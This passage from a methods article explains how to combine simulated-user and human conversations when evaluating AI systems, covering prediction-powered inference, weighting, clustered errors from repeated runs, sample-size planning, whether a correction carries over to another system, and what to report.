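An evaluator who can run 2,000 conversations with a simulator and a few hundred with people can use both, relying on the human conversations to measure how far off the simulator is and on the simulated ones to cover many more cases.

Suppose a system succeeds in 72% of 2,000 simulated conversations, each about a different case. The evaluator takes 200 other cases from the same source and runs each one twice, once with the simulator and once with a person. On these cases, the system succeeds 70% of the time with the simulator and 58% with people. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 60% (72 − 12).

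The correction matters even more when estimating how much asking questions helps. If the same system gets 50% right in the no-question condition, asking appears to add 22 points in the simulated results but 10 in the corrected ones. This assumes that people's opening messages would be as informative as those in the case files.

Statisticians call this calculation the difference estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-Y_i)$$

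Here *f̃* is the result on each of the *N* cases run only with the simulator. On each of the *n* paired cases, *f* is the result with the simulator and *Y* the result with a person. Survey researchers used the method long before language models existed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with predictions from any machine-learning model. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the paired cases measure their average error. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

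$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where each *σ*² is a variance. The first term is the uncertainty in the correction and the second is the uncertainty in the large simulated sample. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 72% with an interval of about 70% to 74%, which is precise and wrong.

The method requires that both sets of cases come from the same population and that nobody used the human results to build the simulator. If a developer adjusts the simulator's prompt until the simulated results match those from the 200 human conversations, then measures the gap between them on the same 200, the gap will look too small.

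### Choosing the cases that people repeat

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it may include few hard cases or few people from a small user group. An evaluator can instead draw a set number of cases from each level of difficulty and recruit a set number of people from each user group. Zhou and colleagues advise that the subset of tasks tested with humans cover every domain and include easier and harder tasks. Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction of a simulator's error can change with difficulty, so a correction based on one level could make results at another level less accurate.

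If the paired sample contains different proportions of hard and easy cases than the source, the average gap between simulated and human results must be weighted by the source proportions. Suppose hard cases make up a quarter of the source but half of the paired sample, and the simulator overstates success by 24 points on hard cases and 4 on easy ones. The unweighted average gap is 14 points, but the weighted average is 9 (0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 4).

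The human sample should include cases on which the simulators agree as well as cases on which they disagree, because simulators can share the same errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found this with survey questions. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, which comparing the models with one another could not reveal. Zerhoudi then set aside for human checking the 20% of comparisons between countries on which the models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were still off by more than ten percentage points, down from 63.7% before any were set aside.

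Within each pair, the system's version and instructions, the medium, the turn limit and the scoring should stay the same, so that only the person answering changes.

### When the correction helps

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it can also make the estimate less certain, depending on how well the simulator's result on a case predicts the result with a person on the same case. These two illustrative sets of 200 paired cases both have success rates of 70% and 58%.

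| Correlation | Both succeed | Only the simulator succeeds | Only the person succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 113 | 27 | 3 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 45 | 21 | 39 |

The average gap is 12 points in both rows, but the two results differ on 30 cases in the first row and 66 in the second. This makes the second row's gap, and any estimate that uses it, less certain. The next table gives the standard error of the corrected estimate in percentage points. Using only the results from people gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

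| Correlation | Full correction | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The table stops at 0.77 because pass-or-fail results with these success rates can't correlate more strongly. Even if every case that succeeded with a person also succeeded with the simulator, the two results would still differ in 24 cases. The formula gives a standard error of 2.4 for a correlation of 0.8, but that correlation is impossible with these success rates.

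At a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator would get a more precise answer by discarding the simulated results. The full correction reduces the standard error only if

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation. In this example the break-even point is 0.51, and unlimited simulation would lower it only to 0.46.

### Giving the simulator less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by letting the data decide how much the simulator counts. Their estimate of an average starts from the human result:

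$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f}-\bar f)$$

The bars denote averages. With *λ* = 1 this is the full correction, and with *λ* = 0 it is the human result alone. In the example it equals 58 + *λ*(72 − 70). The simulator contributes only the information that the 200 paired cases were slightly harder than the other 2,000. The more reliably the simulator tracks difficulty for people, the more of those two points the evaluator should add.

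The best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

This is about 0.69 at a correlation of 0.7, for an estimate of 59.4%, and 0.29 at a correlation of 0.3, for an estimate of 58.6%. The variance, as a share of the variance from people alone, becomes

$$1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}$$

As *N* grows, this approaches 1 − *ρ*². At a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only 9%, because the simulator's results explain only 9% of the variation in people's results. The 2,000 simulated conversations in the example reduce the variance by 8%, about as much as 18 more conversations with people would. At a correlation of 0.7, they reduce it about as much as 160 more conversations with people would.

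The weight itself has to come from the paired cases, and a poor estimate of it can add error. *PPI++* guarantees that the method is no worse than using people alone only in large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method, which splits the data so that no case helps to set its own weight. The correlation has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}}$$

before the method helps. That is about 0.10 with 200 paired cases but 0.35 with 20, so an evaluator with a very small human sample may do better to report it alone.

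### What correlation to expect

The evidence so far suggests that correlations between simulated and human results are closer to 0.3 than 0.7. In SimulatorArena, the correlation was about 0.3 for ratings of single conversations. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients' success at naming conditions hardly predicted real people's success.

Published work seems to have applied these corrections to simulated people only in surveys and experiments, not in long conversations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two applications. One added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The other used 100 human responses with two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

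Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure a simulator's bias would be just as happy using that data alone. They often would be if they only wanted to estimate a single success rate. The simulator is more useful for finding faults, comparing many versions of a system and deciding which to test with people.

A low correlation between simulated and human results doesn't prove that the simulator is bad. Suppose cases vary evenly in difficulty from 0% to 100% success, and the simulator exactly reproduces people's chance of success on every case. The correlation between one simulated result and one human result per case would still be only 0.33, because chance affects whether each attempt succeeds. If the evaluator averages ten simulated runs of each case, the correlation with a single human result rises to 0.53, and the possible reduction in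 variance rises from 11% to 28%. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) also recommends averaging several simulated responses for each person, because relying on one weakens the estimated relationship and adds noise.

### Why ten runs of one case are not ten cases

Averaging repeated runs gives a better estimate for each case, but it doesn't add cases. If the system misses a patient's arteritis because it never asks about the jaw, it will probably miss it again in the next run. For *n* cases with *K* runs each, the standard error is

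$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}/K}{n}}$$

where *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance between cases in their true success rates and *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the second part.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the variance between cases and the variance between runs of the same case, assuming difficulty is spread evenly across cases. On that assumption, one run on each of 2,000 cases gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while ten runs on each of 200 cases give 2.2 points, the same as one run on each of 500 cases. An evaluator who treated the repeated runs as independent would report half the true error. Even unlimited runs of the 200 cases would leave a standard error of 2.0 points.

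This also happens with cases that share a source, such as several written from one patient's record. On three benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the naive ones. The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each case and treat that average as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library, instead resamples whole groups of related results to estimate the error. If each person plays several cases, the evaluator also has to account for the relation between that person's results.

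Making the tested system or simulator less random is not a good substitute for more runs. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges from one third to 100%, depending on the question. If the model always gives its likelier answer, its average score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model itself is unchanged. Removing randomness from a simulator could similarly turn a patient who mentions a symptom 60% of the time into one who always mentions it.

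### How many human conversations to collect

With only the 200 human results, the 95% interval in the example extends 6.8 points either side of 58%. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 375 human conversations. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, with ample simulation and a fitted weight, the required human sample shrinks by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. The evaluator would then need about 191 human conversations at a correlation of 0.7 and 341 at 0.3. A pilot with a few dozen paired cases gives a rough estimate of the correlation, and so of how many conversations to plan for.

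To compare two systems, the evaluator should have people use both on the same cases and analyse the difference on each case. Suppose the systems differ by 8 points overall and their results disagree on 30% of cases. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 360 cases, each run with both systems. How much simulation can reduce this number depends on the correlation between the simulated and human differences. If the correlation is 0.3, running many simulated conversations reduces the number to about 330. A simulator may predict well which cases are hard for both systems but predict poorly where one system beats the other.

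### Whether the correction works for another system

Suppose the system in the example is A, and a second system, B, succeeds on 75% of the same 200 cases with the simulator and 55% with people. B then scores five points higher than A with the simulator but three points lower with people. If the evaluator had tested only A with people and subtracted A's 12-point gap from B's simulated score, the estimate for B would be 63%, eight points too high. B's larger gap could arise if it asks more questions than people are willing to answer.

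If the gap between human and simulated results were the same for both systems, it would cancel when they are compared. To check, the evaluator can calculate the gap (human result minus simulated result) for each system on each case, subtract one system's gap from the other's, and average these differences across cases. Here that average is 8 points. If the differences had a standard deviation of 70 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about −2 to 18 points, so the data would be consistent with equal gaps or with gaps that differ by as much as 18 points. A human sample large enough to correct one system's score may therefore be too small to confirm a ranking.

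Five systems make ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%, so the threshold has to be stricter. *evalci* makes this adjustment. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that compares several systems at once and allows for related cases.

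Persson and colleagues describe when a correction carries over to new data. Once we know the case and the simulated result, knowing which system produced it must not improve our prediction of the human result. The relationship between simulated and human results must also be the same in the new data as in the human sample. Their calculation assumes that the simulator's model, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, so a new version of that model can invalidate a correction even if the tested system hasn't changed. In their example, using archived experiments from the media site Upworthy, raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibration with human data recovered the rest. They conclude that nobody can verify these conditions for a new intervention without human results. For an AI evaluator, each new version of the tested system counts as a new intervention.

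In Zerhoudi's survey study, corrections estimated in seven countries reduced the average error in five others from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The error fell by 12.3 points on the third of the questions where the models' error had been most similar across the first seven countries, and by 1.9 points on the third where it had varied most. An evaluator with human results for four systems can run a similar test by estimating the correction from three and checking it on the fourth.

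Some simulators will almost certainly give wrong results for a better system. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an old sales system that recommends two products equally often. Customers buy one product 80% of the time when it is recommended and the other 20%, so half of all conversations end in a sale. Developers label each recorded conversation with its outcome, then train a simulator to play buyers and non-buyers in equal numbers. A new system that always recommends the better-selling product would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones, because each simulated customer's outcome is fixed in advance. A correction estimated on the old system would be zero, since its real and simulated sales rates are both 50%, so the new system's score would remain 30 percentage points too low.

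Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend controlling the simulator with traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, so that the simulated customer's frustration can depend on what the tested system does.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) distinguishes matching people's overall success rate from failing on the same cases as people do. Only the second gives the high paired correlation that reduces the number of human conversations needed, so the simulator with the closest overall success rate is not necessarily the best one to correct.

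An evaluator who wants to use a simulator without new human conversations should fix the permitted error in advance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends using simulated estimates only after they pass calibration and equivalence checks, and excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation. An equivalence check passes only if the whole confidence interval for the error lies within the permitted range. With a limit of 5 points, the uncorrected simulator in the example clearly fails, because at a correlation of 0.7 the interval for its 12-point gap runs from about 7 to 17.

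### What to report

| Item | What to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator model and prompt | Exact version, sampling settings, and rules for open questions, missing facts and leaving | Changing any of these can change the score and invalidate the correction |
| Case source | Where the cases came from, when someone published them, and who checked them | Models may have memorized the cases, and later records can contain clues to the diagnosis |
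| Disclosure and fabrication rates | Rates from the fact audit for each tested system, with the number of replies checked | An overall rate can hide errors that help one system more than another |
| Results under at least two simulators | Every system's score with each simulator, including one that behaves differently | Shows how much the scores and ranking depend on the simulator, though agreement can hide a shared error |
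| Results by user group | Success rate and number of cases for each group | An average can hide a group the system serves badly, and readers may need to reweight it for their own users |
| Human sample | Who took part, how the evaluator recruited them, numbers of people and cases, and paired results before and after correction | Readers can see whom the correction covers and how uncertain it is |
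| Exact claim supported | System version, task, population, outcome and uncertainty | Readers may otherwise apply the result to real patients or a later version |

If the cases in the example were medical, volunteers acted them out, and the paired correlation was 0.7, the evaluator might claim, "With adult volunteers acting out cases from this source, the tested version chooses the right care in an estimated 60% of conversations (95% interval 54.5% to 65.5%)." With only the 2,000 simulated conversations, the evaluator could claim only that the system chose the right care in 72% of conversations with the named simulator.
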